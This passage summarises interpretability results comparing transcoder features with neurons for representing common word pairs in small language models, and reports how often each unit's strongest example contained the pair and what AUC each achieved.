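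Pairs of words are a more systematic case, and closer to names. The researchers tested 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best separated texts containing the pair from texts with only one of the two words in place. They then checked whether the text that activated each most strongly contained the pair. It did for 75.6% of pairs with features and for none with neurons. The chosen neurons carried information about the pairs but weren't specific to any one pair. Their average AUC was 0.85 to 0.89 depending on the layer, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the features.

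"Michael Jordan" is a pair of this kind, and the 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues has a feature for it in its first MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues failed to explain, neuron by neuron, how early layers look up athletes' sports. A dictionary of learned features therefore seems most likely to help where the model combines the parts of a name.

It is less certain whether the model itself uses such a unit. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder and an ordinary one separated the word pairs about equally well, but the strongest example contained the pair for 21.7% of the chosen features in the Matryoshka transcoder and only 2.6% in the ordinary one. Both were trained on the same MLP layers, so the training method largely determined whether a pair got its own feature.
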